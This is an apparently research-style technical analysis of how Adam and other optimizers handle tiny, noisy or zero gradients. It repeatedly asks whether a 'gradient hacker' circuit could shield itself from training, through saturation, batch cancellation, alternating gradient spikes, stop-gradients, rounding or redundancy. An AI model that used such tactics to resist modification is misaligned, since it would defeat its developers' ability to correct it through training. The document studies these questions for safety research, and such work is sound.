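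Having many inputs also speeds up SGD. With a learning rate of 0.1, SGD needs about 8,000 steps instead of 33 million, so this particular unit would not be protected from SGD in a long training run either. Many inputs also weaken the protection that ε provides. At z = 30 with the default ε, Adam needs about 26,000 steps, compared with 107 million for a single parameter.

These numbers assume that the inputs are the same on every batch. In a real network, different examples activate different inputs, sometimes with opposite signs, and the changes partly cancel. So the calculation gives a lower limit on how long a unit of this size takes to change, just as the single trained parameter is a pessimistic case for Adam. The movement of individual weights is still a poor guide to whether a circuit has changed, because the unit goes from fully on to neither on nor off while each of its 4,096 weights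 moves by less than 0.004.

### Gradients that vanish as the fit improves

Saturation makes a unit's gradients tiny and hinders learning. Gradients also become tiny when a network has learned its task well, a case that optimization theorists have studied in detail. A circuit that contributes to an almost perfect answer would similarly receive tiny gradients, because little error would remain to correct.

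One version is a very flat minimum. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Adam Convergence on Highly Degenerate Polynomials*, analyse losses of the form x^k/k, where k is an even number of at least 4. The slope and the curvature both vanish as x approaches the minimum at 0. Gradient descent slows to a power law, with x shrinking in proportion to t^(−1/(k−2)), and momentum does not improve the exponent. With ε set to zero and suitable decay rates, Adam instead multiplies x by a fixed factor per step once it is close enough to the minimum:

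β2^(1/(2(k−2)))

For k = 4, the main condition is β1 < β2, which the default values satisfy. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 needs about 5 million steps to shrink x from 0.01 to 0.001, while Adam in this regime needs about 9,200.

Adam achieves this with tiny steps rather than full-size ones. The second moment can shrink by at most a factor of β2 per step, so √v stays much larger than the falling gradient. But √v also keeps falling, so the effective learning rate α/√v grows exponentially. At x = 0.001 with α = 0.001, the gradient is 10⁻⁹, below the default ε, while √v is still about 4 × 10⁻⁶. When the gradient is changing, the threshold is therefore reached when √v falls to ε, which here happens much later than when the gradient does.

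Bai and colleagues point out that a nonzero ε eventually dominates the denominator of Adam's update and turns Adam into gradient descent with momentum. Their theorem covers convergence to a minimum for a single variable without noise, and doesn't address how Adam leaves a plateau.

The other version is classification of separable data, meaning data for which the model can get every example right. The logistic loss for one example is log(1 + e^−q), where q is the score in favour of the correct class. This loss never reaches zero, and training can always lower it by raising q, but the gradient shrinks like e^−q, as in a saturated sigmoid.

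Zhang, Zou and Cao prove what Adam does in this situation when the model is linear and ε is exactly zero. They assume that each step uses the whole dataset, that β1 is no larger than β2, that every weight has a nonzero gradient at the start, and that the learning rates shrink towards zero slowly enough for their sum to be infinite. A further technical condition holds for common schedules. After some initial period, the loss then falls at least as fast as a constant times

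exp(−(γ/4)·Σα)

where Σα is the sum of the learning rates since that period and γ is the largest achievable margin. The gradient's size does not appear in the bound at all, so vanishing gradients no longer stall the training.

The theorem also describes which weights grow. The margin is the lowest score on any example, divided by the size of the weight vector. Gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest ℓ2 margin, where size is Euclidean length. Adam without ε converges to the direction with the largest ℓ∞ margin, where size is the magnitude of the largest weight. Smaller weights can then grow without increasing the size, so even weakly informative features end up with large weights.

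When a model trains on a single example with features 1 and 0.001, the second weight's gradient is always 1,000 times smaller than the first's. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent keeps the second weight 1,000 times smaller than the first, while Adam without ε keeps the two weights equal.

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *The Implicit Regularization for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks*, had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They studied networks in which multiplying all parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant, such as ReLU networks without biases. They assumed the network eventually classifies all the training data correctly, left out momentum, and kept a positive ε inside the square root.

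As the gradients vanish, v vanishes too, and every parameter's multiplier approaches the same value, 1/√ε. Adam then behaves like gradient descent, and the parameters approach a direction that satisfies the standard conditions for the largest ℓ2 margin. Wang and colleagues considered this a benefit because Adam would train quickly at first and still find the solution they expected to generalise better.

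Both results are correct. They differ because any positive ε eventually dominates over infinitely many steps. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers seldom train long enough for this to happen. They tested this on 50 random examples with 50 features, using the one of ten datasets on which the two margins differed most. After a million steps, Adam with ε = 10⁻⁸ behaved much like Adam without ε, and both approached the largest ℓ∞ margin while gradient descent did not.

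The theorem with a positive ε is true of the example with two features, but no training run would get close to the direction it predicts. With α = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸ outside the root, both weights grow together, much as they would without ε, until they reach about 11.5. There the second weight's gradient falls below ε, so that weight almost stops and the first gradually pulls ahead. But the first weight's gradient soon falls below ε as well, and each further unit of growth then takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before. Adam would need about 10⁴⁵ steps to make the first weight even ten times as large as the second.

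*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends the result without ε from linear models to smooth networks of the kind that Wang and colleagues studied, and it includes momentum. The proof assumes that the direction of the parameters converges and that the network classifies every example correctly with a margin that does not shrink to zero. It covers ordinary ReLU networks only under an extra assumption, which the paper's experiments appear to violate.

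In those experiments, small networks were trained to classify 2,048 handwritten digits as odd or even until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Adam achieved larger ℓ∞ margins than normalised gradient descent with both ordinary and smooth ReLUs. Gronich and Vardi set ε to 10⁻²⁰ so that it would be negligible relative to the gradients. The default of 10⁻⁸ might well have affected the results at such a low loss, so the experiments support the theory that omits ε more than they support the claim that ε is negligible in practice.

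The assumption that every step uses the whole dataset also matters. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) studies Adam with one example per step and constructs datasets on which it provably converges to the largest ℓ2 margin, as gradient descent does, instead of the largest ℓ∞ margin. On other datasets, it still reaches the largest ℓ∞ margin. Sign descent with momentum does not depend on the batches in this way. So even on separable data, how far Adam makes up for a small gradient depends on how that gradient varies between examples.

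## Theory: noisy, interrupted and suddenly reduced gradients

Each training batch is a different sample of the data, so a parameter's gradient varies from step to step. Let μ be its average over many batches and σ its standard deviation between batches. The first moment m then fluctuates around μ and the second moment v around μ² + σ², so Adam's average step is about

−α·μ/√(μ² + σ²)

The size of this step is α times 1/√(1 + r), the factor from the description of the Adam update. Balles and Hennig (2017) derived this factor in *Dissecting Adam*.

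### What has to be small

As noted earlier, shrinking μ and σ together leaves the average step unchanged, but shrinking only μ does not. If the two start out equal, dividing μ by 1,000 cuts the average step from 71% of full size to 0.1%. So above ε, a small gradient slows training only if its signal-to-noise ratio is also low. Noise also affects whether a parameter is above ε, because Adam adds ε to roughly √(μ² + σ²). For example, a parameter with μ = 10⁻¹⁰ and σ = 10⁻⁶ is well above the default ε, but its average step is tiny because μ/σ is only 0.0001.

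Saturation shrinks the gradient but doesn't necessarily lower the ratio. If a sigmoid's input z is the same on every example, saturation multiplies μ and σ by the same slope, so the ratio stays the same. If z varies, the examples closest to the sigmoid's middle dominate the gradient and the ratio falls. For example, if z is normally distributed with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 2, and the upstream gradient is always 1, the ratio for a single example is about 0.14. Averaging over a batch of 256 independent examples raises it to 2.2, and the average step is then 91% of full size. These results depend on the spread of z and not on its mean, but a circuit that saturates itself by enlarging its weights also increases that spread.

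Balles and Hennig also give a reason to shorten noisy steps. If the gradient is normally distributed and the ratio is 0.01, the sign of a single batch's gradient is correct only 50.4% of the time. They scale that sign by the factor that brings it closest, on average, to the true sign. This factor is 0.008 here, and Adam's is 0.01. The two are also close at other ratios, although Adam applies its factor to the sign of m, which is more reliable than the sign of one gradient.

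Developers can partly offset the shortening. *MoLS* (2026) observes that a low ratio weakens the useful part of Adam's update, and it sets a separate learning rate for each module of a language model according to that module's ratio. But a higher learning rate also enlarges the random part of the movement.

### Drift and random walk at a ratio of 0.01

At a ratio of 0.01, the parameter drifts by 0.01·α per step, or 1% of a full-size step, in the direction that lowers the loss. Noise also moves it at random. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that under independent updates with an average of zero, the expected squared distance from the start grows in proportion to the number of steps. The distance itself therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

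Momentum complicates this for Adam, because successive steps share past gradients. With β1 = 0.9, noise makes a typical single step only about 0.23·α. But *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) shows that over blocks much longer than m's memory, the accumulated noise has the same variance as it would without momentum. After T steps, the two contributions are therefore

drift: 0.01·α·T

random walk: about α·√T

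Drift and noise are equal at T = 10,000, when each is 100 times the learning rate. After a million steps, the drift is ten times the noise. In general, drift overtakes noise after about (σ/μ)² steps, which is a million steps when μ/σ is 0.001.

SGD has the same crossover, because Adam rescales the drift and the noise together. But if μ and σ are both tiny, SGD hardly moves the parameter through either drift or noise, while Adam moves it as far as it would with large gradients that have the same ratio of μ to σ.

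Under the Bielik schedule, ignoring weight decay, a steady gradient would move a weight by about 4.6. With a ratio of 0.01, the drift would be about 0.046 and the random walk about 0.009. With a ratio of 0.001, the drift would be only 0.0046, and noise would account for most of the movement. A random change of 0.009 is substantial for a weight of 0.02, so even a circuit whose gradients are pure noise might change. But if the random changes raised the loss, they would create a gradient that pushes the weight back.

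Drift can overtake random movement sooner for a whole circuit than for one weight. If 4,096 weights feed the same unit and their noise is independent, their drifts add up in full while their random movements partly cancel, so drift dominates the unit's input within a few steps. But weights of the same unit share the signal from the loss, so their noise is not independent and the speedup is smaller.

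### A test with rare examples

*Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta, 2026) tests this account of Adam on artificial languages. Its simplest model is a table of scores for predicting the second token of a pair from the first. Each score receives a gradient only from examples that begin with its first token, about one in V for a vocabulary of V tokens.

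In grammars with few rules, making V four times larger divides the average gradient by four but its spread by only two. SGD should then need four times as many steps and Adam about twice as many, apart from a logarithmic factor. In grammars with many weak rules, the predicted time grows with V for Adam and with V² for SGD. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta trained the table with Adam on batches of two examples, for vocabularies of 128 to 512 tokens. Training time grew as predicted in both kinds of grammar, though they fitted the constant of proportionality. They did not run the SGD comparison.

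The theory also predicts that Adam becomes sign descent once batches contain more than about σ²/μ² examples, with μ and σ measured on single examples. Training time should then no longer grow as a power of V. But for transformers trained on sparse grammars with batches of 128, which is above that limit, training time still grew roughly as V^0.44. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta therefore treat the argument as only a heuristic for transformers. The test on the table is still good evidence that Adam's speed depends on the ratio and not the average gradient.

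### Cancellation within a batch

Millidge suggested that a gradient hacker might raise the loss on some examples and lower it on others, so that the gradients cancel when averaged over the batch. If they cancel exactly in every batch, the gradient is zero and Adam has nothing to rescale. This is hard to arrange because developers usually choose the batches at random.

If the gradients cancel only over the whole dataset, each batch leaves a remainder. Suppose half the examples give a gradient of +1 and half give −1. In a random batch of 1,000, the average gradient is typically about +0.03 or −0.03. Larger batches shrink this remainder, which slows SGD's random walk but not Adam's, because v shrinks with the remainder.

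Imperfect cancellation also produces larger average steps as batches grow. If 50.5% of the examples push one way and 49.5% the other, the average gradient is 0.01 and the spread for a single example is about 1. A batch of B independent examples multiplies the ratio of average to spread by √B. The ratio is 0.16 for 256 examples. For 10,000 examples it is 1, which gives average steps of 71% of full size. To keep the ratio at 0.01 with a million examples per batch, the average gradient would have to be 100,000 times smaller than the single-example spread. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so a batch of a million tokens contains fewer than a million independent examples.

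This kind of balance also occurs at any ordinary minimum of the loss, where the gradients of different examples cancel on average. A circuit there is therefore subject to the random walk but not to drift.

### When noise removes the rescaling

The effect of Adam's denominator is easier to see when noise comes from outside the data, as in differentially private training, which limits what a model can reveal about any single training example. It clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and adds random noise to the total. Tang, Shpilevskiy and Lécuyer (2024) show in *DP-AdamBC* that this noise largely turns Adam into SGD with momentum.

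The added noise averages to zero, so it does not change m on average. But it adds a constant, Φ, to v. For a small and steady gradient g, the average step becomes

−α·g/√(g² + Φ)

This is the formula for an ε inside the square root, with Φ replacing ε. In one of their experiments, which trained a text classifier with batches of 256, Φ was 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ and the threshold √Φ was about 0.00016.

Tang and colleagues compare two parameters whose gradients have little noise of their own, one with g² = 0.1·Φ and the other with g² = 10·Φ. Without the added noise, both would take full-size steps. With it, Tang and colleagues report steps of about 0.1 and 1 times the learning rate, but their formula gives 0.30 and 0.95. Either way, no single change to the learning rate can make the steps equal.

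Most parameters in the classifier were far below the threshold. The added noise increased the median v after 10,000 steps about 60,000-fold, from 4.1 × 10⁻¹³ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. With the noise, the denominator was nearly the same for every parameter, as in SGD. When Tang and colleagues trained the classifier using SGD with momentum and a matching learning-rate schedule, the training loss was almost identical.

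To separate the effect of the denominator from that of the noise, they also added a constant to v in runs with clipping but no noise, and performance worsened as the constant grew. Subtracting Φ from v in private training raised accuracy on this task from 52.6% to 56.1% at the loosest privacy setting. The correction helped less on an image task where SGD was already better than Adam, raising accuracy from 62.2% to 63.4%, while private SGD reached 65.3%. These results are for whole models, not particular parameters, but the measurements of v show directly how the normalisation disappears.

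Such noise partly restores the protection that tiny gradients give a circuit. Without noise, a steady gradient of 6.4 × 10⁻⁷, the square root of the median v in that case, would produce nearly full-size steps. With noise, the drift from this gradient is only 0.4% of full size per step and takes about 60,000 steps to overtake the random walk. The noise therefore slows movement in the direction of training, but the random walk continues at Adam's usual pace and can still damage the circuit.

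### A gradient that stops

So far the gradient has had a stable average and spread. When it changes abruptly, Adam's running averages of past gradients affect how the step size responds. The following cases assume β1 = 0.9, a negligible ε and enough earlier training to make bias correction irrelevant. The table compares the default β2 of 0.999 with 0.95. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) gives 0.95 to 0.98 as the common range of β2 for language models.

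| | β2 = 0.999 | β2 = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Further movement after a steady gradient stops | 9.0·α | 12.1·α |
| First step from one isolated gradient | 3.2·α | 0.45·α |
| Total movement from one isolated gradient | 32·α | 5.8·α |
| Time for v to adjust to a 100,000-fold cut | 23,000 steps | 450 steps |

Take a gradient that has long been g and then becomes exactly zero, perhaps because a ReLU has switched off. At that moment, m = g and √v = |g|. Each later step multiplies m by β1 and √v by √β2, so the parameter's steps shrink by the factor

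q = β1/√β2

The ratio q is 0.900 for β2 = 0.999 and 0.923 for β2 = 0.95. The remaining steps add up to q/(1 − q) learning rates, which gives the first row of the table. There is more coasting with β2 = 0.95 because v falls faster while m is still fading. A circuit that blocks its gradient therefore still moves by the equivalent of about ten full-size steps, however small the gradient was before.

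### One gradient after a long silence

Now suppose that both averages have faded to zero and a single gradient g arrives. Then m = (1 − β1)·g and v = (1 − β2)·g², so the first step is

α·(1 − β1)/√(1 − β2)

With β2 = 0.999 this is 0.1/0.032, or 3.2 learning rates. Each later step is q times the previous one, with the same q as before, so the total is the first step divided by 1 − q.

The size of g cancels again, but the threshold is higher than for a steady gradient because v contains only a small fraction of g². The gradient must be well above ε/√(1 − β2), which for the default ε is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ with β2 = 0.999 and 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ with β2 = 0.95. Above that level, a circuit that receives no gradient for 10,000 steps and then one of 0.00001 moves as far as if that gradient had been 1. Rare rewards in reinforcement learning could produce such gradients.

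If the new gradient persists, the steps grow at first because m adjusts to it faster than v does. With β2 = 0.999, they peak at 6.6 times the learning rate after 12 steps and are still 26% above the learning rate after 1,000 steps. With β2 = 0.95, they peak at 1.10 times the learning rate after 20 steps.

### How large a step can be

These peaks contradict the original Adam paper, in which Kingma and Ba state that a step cannot exceed the larger of α, the learning rate, and α·(1 − β1)/√(1 − β2). The limit would be 3.2 times the learning rate for β2 = 0.999 and 1 times the learning rate for β2 = 0.95. They treat the isolated gradient as the worst case, and argue that in other cases a gradient's average cannot exceed the square root of its average square.

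*Remark #2*, a May 2026 post by the blogger nor, explains the mistake. The inequality holds only when both averages, m and v, use the same weights for past gradients, which requires β1 = β2. The largest step comes from a gradient that keeps its sign and grows by a factor of β2/β1 at every step, not from an isolated gradient. With β1 = 0.9, that growth is 11% per step for β2 = 0.999 and 5.6% for β2 = 0.95.

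Patitucci and Mokhtari (2026), in *Adaptive Optimization via Momentum on Variance-Normalized Gradients*, give the corrected limit in closed form for β2 > β1²:

α·(1 − β1)/√(1 − β2) · 1/√(1 − β1²/β2)

With β1 = 0.9, the limit on Adam's step size is 7.3 learning rates for β2 = 0.999, as in Zhang, Zou and Cao's lemma, and 1.17 for β2 = 0.95. *The Convergence Behavior of Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) proves a looser limit of α·√((1 − β1)/(1 − β2)), which gives 10 and 1.4 learning rates for the same settings. When β1 = β2, both limits reduce to one learning rate, which matches the formula for equal decay rates in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*. No fixed limit exists if β1² is at least as large as β2, but the usual settings are far from that case.

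The correction matters little for the question of tiny gradients, because it changes only how far Adam can exceed a full-size step. But it means a circuit newly exposed to training can move about twice as fast as the original paper allows.

### A gradient that suddenly shrinks

Adam's running averages can also protect a parameter. Suppose its gradient has long been G and suddenly falls to G/100,000 because a unit has saturated. The parameter keeps moving for a while because m still contains the old gradients, but m settles at the new value within about 110 steps. √v is still close to G by then, so Adam divides the small gradient by a large number, and the parameter takes tiny steps until the old gradients have decayed out of v.

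The remnant of the old gradient in √v shrinks by √β2 per step. It reaches the new gradient's size after

2·ln(100,000)/ln(1/β2)

steps, which is about 23,000 for β2 = 0.999, 1,140 for 0.98 and 450 for 0.95. The parameter's step is then 71% of full size. Most of the recovery comes late. With β2 = 0.999, the step is still below 1% of full size after 13,000 steps and reaches half only after about 22,000.

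This protection lasts for less than a tenth of Bielik's 270,000 steps with β2 = 0.999 and about 0.2% of them with β2 = 0.95. Making the gradient another ten times smaller adds only 4,600 and 90 steps, respectively, as long as the new gradient stays above ε. The protection also disappears if developers start fine-tuning with a new optimizer, because v starts again at zero and bias correction makes the first step full-size.

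A slow decline gives no comparable protection, as the noise-free calculations showed. *AdaX* (2020) shows that when a gradient shrinks by a constant factor λ at every step, its ratio to √v settles at a constant as long as λ² is greater than β2. In a 100,000-fold decline, the gradient therefore keeps shrinking faster than √v only if the decline takes less than about 23,000 steps with β2 = 0.999, or 450 with β2 = 0.95.

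Changes in gradient size affect Adam's steps in real training. In *Why β1 = β2 Is Dynamically Special in Adam*, Fernández-Hernández, Pérez-Corral and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on images of digits. Each step used the whole dataset, so there was no batch noise. They split Adam's updates into three parts, counting only parameters whose gradients had kept their sign for 1,000 steps. With β1 = β2 = 0.9, the sign of the gradient accounted for 98% of the update. With β2 = 0.999, it accounted for 42%, the mismatch between the two memories for 45%, and other effects for the rest.

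Some variants of Adam would make the protection permanent. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019) introduced one of them, AMSGrad, to guarantee convergence. AMSGrad uses the largest v so far in the denominator of its update, instead of the current v. A parameter whose gradient was once 100,000 times larger would take steps 1/100,000 of full size for the rest of training.

Under ordinary Adam, a circuit could hold a parameter in place better with occasional large gradients of alternating sign than with tiny gradients alone, because each large gradient raises v and shrinks the steps that follow. Suppose the parameter's steady gradient is 0.00001 and a gradient of 1 arrives every 10,000 steps, with alternating signs. With β2 = 0.999, each spike moves the parameter by about 32 learning rates, but the next spike moves it back. Between spikes, the steady gradient moves it by only about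 94 learning rates, instead of the 10,000 it would without them. With β2 = 0.95, the spikes would have to come every few hundred steps. Gradient clipping makes this harder because it limits the size of the spikes. Stale values of v are also a common explanation for sudden jumps in the loss. No one appears to have shown that a network could produce such a pattern deliberately.

### The same total gradient in different patterns

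The next table compares cases with the same average gradient, 10⁻⁶ over 100,000 steps. In every row, SGD therefore moves the parameter by about 0.1·α in total, apart from noise. The other columns give the movement under Adam as a multiple of the learning rate α, with the default ε and constant α.

| Pattern of gradients | β2 = 0.999 | β2 = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ at every step | 99,000 | 99,000 |
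| The same, after a long period at 0.1 | 78,000 | 99,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ once every 100 steps | 9,800 | 5,800 |
| Average of 10⁻⁶ with a spread of 10⁻⁴ | 1,000, plus or minus 320 | 1,000, plus or minus 320 |
| 0.01 once every 10,000 steps | 320 | 58 |
| 0.1 once | 32 | 5.8 |

Adam moves the parameter more than 3,000 times further when the gradient arrives in small, steady amounts than when it arrives all at once. The worst case for a protected circuit is therefore a steady gradient leak, even a tiny one. Leaks that are rare or that push in conflicting directions change the circuit much less.

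The calculation assumes that the gradients are fixed in advance, but a circuit's gradients would change as its parameters moved. Under this assumption, dividing all the gradients in the table by ten would reduce SGD's movement tenfold and Adam's by less than 10%. If a circuit cannot block its gradients completely, making them rarer or less consistent would protect it much more than making them smaller, unless they shrink to near ε.

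## Theory: what an exactly zero gradient requires and costs

If a parameter's gradient has always been exactly zero, Adam's update is α·0/(0 + ε) = 0, so the parameter doesn't move. A large enough multiplier would bring any nonzero gradient up to full size, but no multiplier changes zero, so a smaller ε or a higher learning rate makes no difference. A circuit whose gradients are zero on every batch is therefore as safe from Adam as from SGD, apart from weight decay, which moves parameters even without a gradient.

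Optimizers that work on whole matrices can still move a single weight whose gradient is zero. Suppose a gradient matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 0). When Muon sets both singular values to one, the rows become about (0.45, 0.89) and (0.89, −0.45), so the weight with the zero gradient moves as far as the top-left weight, whose gradient is 1. But a row of zeros stays at zero, so a unit whose incoming weights all have zero gradients is protected from Muon too.

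### Exact zeros in smooth networks

A smooth network almost never produces an exact zero by chance. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that a transformer with smooth activations such as tanh or GELU is a real-analytic function of its parameters, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, and a random draw from a continuous distribution lands in that set with probability zero. Nikolaou and colleagues use this to show that different prompts almost surely produce different internal representations, and also show that gradient descent from a random start does not reach such a set in any finite number of steps.

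The same reasoning applies to gradients, because the partial derivatives of an analytic loss are also analytic. For a given batch, a parameter's gradient is either zero for all parameter values or nonzero for almost all of them. For example, in a model with separate input and output embeddings, the input embedding of a word that does not occur in the batch always has a zero gradient, because the loss on that batch does not depend on it.

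The proof assumes exact arithmetic and smooth components, so a network can avoid its conclusion only through rounding or a component with flat pieces. ReLU is one such component. At an input of −5, its slope is exactly zero, while GELU's is about −0.000007, roughly 700 times the default ε in magnitude.

### Gao's routes to a zero gradient

*Obstacles to gradient hacking* summarises an online discussion in which participants tried and failed to build a gradient hacker by hand. Their design had a subnetwork with its own objective, functions that turned the model's inputs into training examples for that subnetwork, and an enforcement mechanism that spoiled the model's output when the subnetwork did badly. Without protection for these parts, training would make the objective easier until it was constant, and would disable the enforcement. Gao therefore listed ways to stop gradient descent from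 changing part of a network.

The simplest way to get an exactly zero gradient is to multiply the circuit's output by zero. If the network uses c·f, where f is the circuit's output and c is a multiplier, the chain rule puts a factor of c into the gradient of every parameter inside the circuit. With c = 0, all of these gradients are zero. But the gradient for c contains f instead of c, so it is usually not zero. If c is an ordinary parameter, one Adam step at a learning rate of 0.001 moves it to about 0.001 or −0.001. The circuit's gradients are then about a thousandth of their size at c = 1, and Adam scales them up to roughly full size. The protection lasts only if something holds c at zero.

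A ReLU that never activates can produce an exactly zero gradient, as in the blocked layers of Pope's experiment. Its slope and output are both zero, so the gradients for its incoming and outgoing weights are also zero.

A staircase function would let information through. Rounding a number to the nearest tenth, for example, preserves most of the number, but the slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps. A ReLU network can build a single step from two units:

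ReLU(k·x) − ReLU(k·x − 1)

For positive k, this is 0 when x is negative, rises to 1 over a distance of 1/k, and then stays at 1 because the slopes k and −k cancel. Gao doubted that a network could easily learn a staircase or keep it stable, and a short calculation supports this doubt. On the upper flat part, the two copies of k have gradients of opposite sign. Adam's first step therefore moves one up and the other down by 0.001, which gives the flat part a slope of 0.002 or −0.002. Gradients can then pass back to whatever produces x.

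A stop-gradient passes a value forward but passes back a gradient of zero. Developers sometimes build one into an architecture, and a model could use it. Gao's other example is reinforcement learning of language models, where the model produces a token and then reads it back as input. The token carries information, but no derivative passes through it. The parameters that produced the token are not protected, because they still receive a gradient through its probability. There are exceptions, such as when every answer in a group gets the same reward.

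A model could also rely on fixed operations in the architecture that have no parameters to change. Gao considered an attention layer that would compare the subnetwork's prediction with its target and pass on the honest output if they matched. This would require queries and keys of unit length, which the usual attention layer does not have. Some newer transformers do normalise both, a change known as QK-norm (Naihin and Stambler, *Size Doesn't Matter*, 2026). The comparison would then be fixed, but the weights that produce the queries and keys would remain trainable.

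Rounding can turn a small gradient into an exact zero. Suppose a program stores a sigmoid's output s and later computes the slope as s·(1 − s). In 32-bit arithmetic, s rounds to exactly 1 near z = 17. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, this happens near z = 6, where the true slope is still about 0.002, or 200,000 times Adam's default ε. With an upstream gradient of 1, the true gradient doesn't fall to ε until z = 18.4, so rounding can protect the unit before ε matters. This doesn't happen at z = −17, where the computed slope stays nonzero because both formats can represent much smaller differences near 0 than near 1. The effect also disappears if the program computes the slope directly from z.

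### The cost of a zero gradient

Multiplying by zero prevents the circuit from affecting anything else during training, which is the same drawback Gao saw in Pope's blocked ReLUs. Staircases, stop-gradients and rounding avoid this drawback, but training can still change the circuit's connection to the rest of the network.

Suppose the protected circuit outputs s, and the next layer multiplies s by a weight c. The gradient for c is u·s, where u is the slope of the loss with respect to the product. This gradient is zero if s is zero, but then the circuit has no influence. If s is not zero, training can reduce the circuit's influence by shrinking c, without changing the circuit itself. Another block placed after c would protect c, but the next weight along would have the same problem. For example, a sigmoid that rounds to 1 protects its incoming weights but not its outgoing ones. The connection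 through c is fairly secure only if the circuit's influence does not raise the loss, so that u averages to zero.

A further difficulty in *Obstacles to gradient hacking* was that the enforcement mechanism had to stay unchanged while still passing gradients back to the subnetwork it was meant to train. A stop-gradient would block both the updates to the mechanism and the gradients to the subnetwork. Gao thought fixed structure in the architecture was probably the best solution for this part, but found none that worked reliably across architectures.

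A circuit that needs no influence during training could still work with an exactly zero gradient. For example, it might act only on inputs that never occur in the training data, with a closed ReLU keeping it inactive until such an input appears. But nothing in training would push the model to form such a circuit or to keep supplying it with suitable inputs.

### The dispute over redundancy

Protecting a circuit with two redundant pieces of logic seemed to offer both influence and a zero gradient. One reply under Gao's post pointed out that gradient descent changes many weights at once. The commenter who had proposed the redundancy answered that SGD still moves a weight only if that weight's partial derivative is nonzero.

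Gao countered by proving that if a combining function C never passes a gradient to the copies where they agree, then C must be constant wherever they agree. The proof assumes that the copies influence the network only through C. It also assumes that C is continuous, and differentiable except at countably many points. Gao chose this condition to allow ReLUs but exclude staircases. Continuity alone is not enough, because the Cantor function rises continuously from 0 to 1 even though its slope is zero almost everywhere.

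Another comment was about the gradient of min(x, y), which has a kink wherever x and y are equal. Training software assigns slopes there, typically 1 to one input and 0 to the other, or one half to each, so at least one copy receives a gradient.

To illustrate the objection that redundancy needs no combining function, the commenter used the example of an image classifier for animals. One piece of logic could be in the part that counts legs and the other in the part that estimates size. Each could spoil its own computation under the same condition, and either failure alone would ruin the answer.

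A small example suggests that the commenter is right about the zero but wrong about the protection. Let a and b, between 0 and 1, be the strengths of the two pieces, and let their combined effect on the loss be

L = 1 − (1 − a)·(1 − b)

At a = b = 1, both partial derivatives are zero. This doesn't contradict Gao's proof, because they are zero only at this one value and not wherever a and b agree. At a = b = 0.999, both gradients are 0.001, and training weakens both pieces. With a learning rate of 0.001, SGD needs about 6,200 steps to bring the strengths down to 0.5, while Adam needs at most 500. Unless both strengths are exactly 1, redundancy only makes the gradients tiny, and Adam removes most of the protection.

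### Dead latents in sparse autoencoders

Exactly zero gradients occur in practice, and sparse autoencoders are the best-documented case. Interpretability researchers train these networks to describe a model's internal activations as combinations of a few features, called latents, from a large dictionary. A ReLU, or a rule that keeps only the k largest values, sets most latents to zero on any given input. A latent that stops activating on all inputs is called dead, and its weights no longer receive a gradient from the reconstruction loss.

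Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no countermeasures. They also cite an earlier autoencoder, trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

Gao and colleagues used Adam and had trouble with both tiny and zero gradients. Averaging over the batch often made the gradients so small that ε interfered with Adam's scale invariance, which they fixed by lowering ε to 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ or less. Dead latents received no gradient, so they had to create a new source of it. They added an auxiliary loss that trains some of the dead latents, typically 512, to reconstruct what the live latents missed. They also initialized the encoder's weights as the transpose of the decoder's. With both measures, only 7% of the 16 million latents in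 their largest autoencoder were dead.

Researchers still rely on such losses. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to medical search, 29% of the latents for one embedding model never fired on any training input. The auxiliary loss reduced this to 0.4%, though results varied widely between three runs. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts the same loss to transcoders, a related kind of network. Naihin and Stambler's standard autoencoder, trained with Adam and the auxiliary loss, had no dead features on the language model Qwen3-8B. But a variant that let the encoder weights grow freely ended with 93% of its features dead.

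Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated why far more features die on some models than on others. With identical settings, almost none died on GPT-2, but 72% died on the protein-structure model AlphaFold3. They traced most of the difference to a large constant offset in the activations. At the start of training, this offset pushes some features permanently below zero and keeps others from ever being among the k selected.

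Simon and colleagues then followed dead features through two million training steps on artificial data. At a moderately large offset, features that had lost the competition revived within about 200,000 steps, because the live features above them shrank. Features stuck below zero revived much more slowly, as a shared bias gradually learned to cancel the offset. With that bias frozen, these features stayed dead to the end. At larger offsets, 75% to 90% of all features were still dead after two million steps, even with a trainable bias. The auxiliary loss did little for features stuck below zero, because it also applies a ReLU, which gives them no gradient.

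The frozen-bias experiment is direct evidence that a gradient can stay exactly zero for a whole training run. But the same features revived when the bias was trainable, even though their own weights had received no gradient. The protection of a circuit behind a closed ReLU therefore depends on all the parameters that feed the ReLU, and training usually keeps changing those parameters because they have other uses.

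### Zero on every input or only on most

Many "dead" latents still receive a nonzero gradient on some training inputs. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead once it has been inactive for 10 million tokens, which is only about 76 steps at the batch size of 131,072 tokens they used in most experiments. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on artificial data, reports that some latents classified as dead still fire, but at intervals much longer than the detection window.

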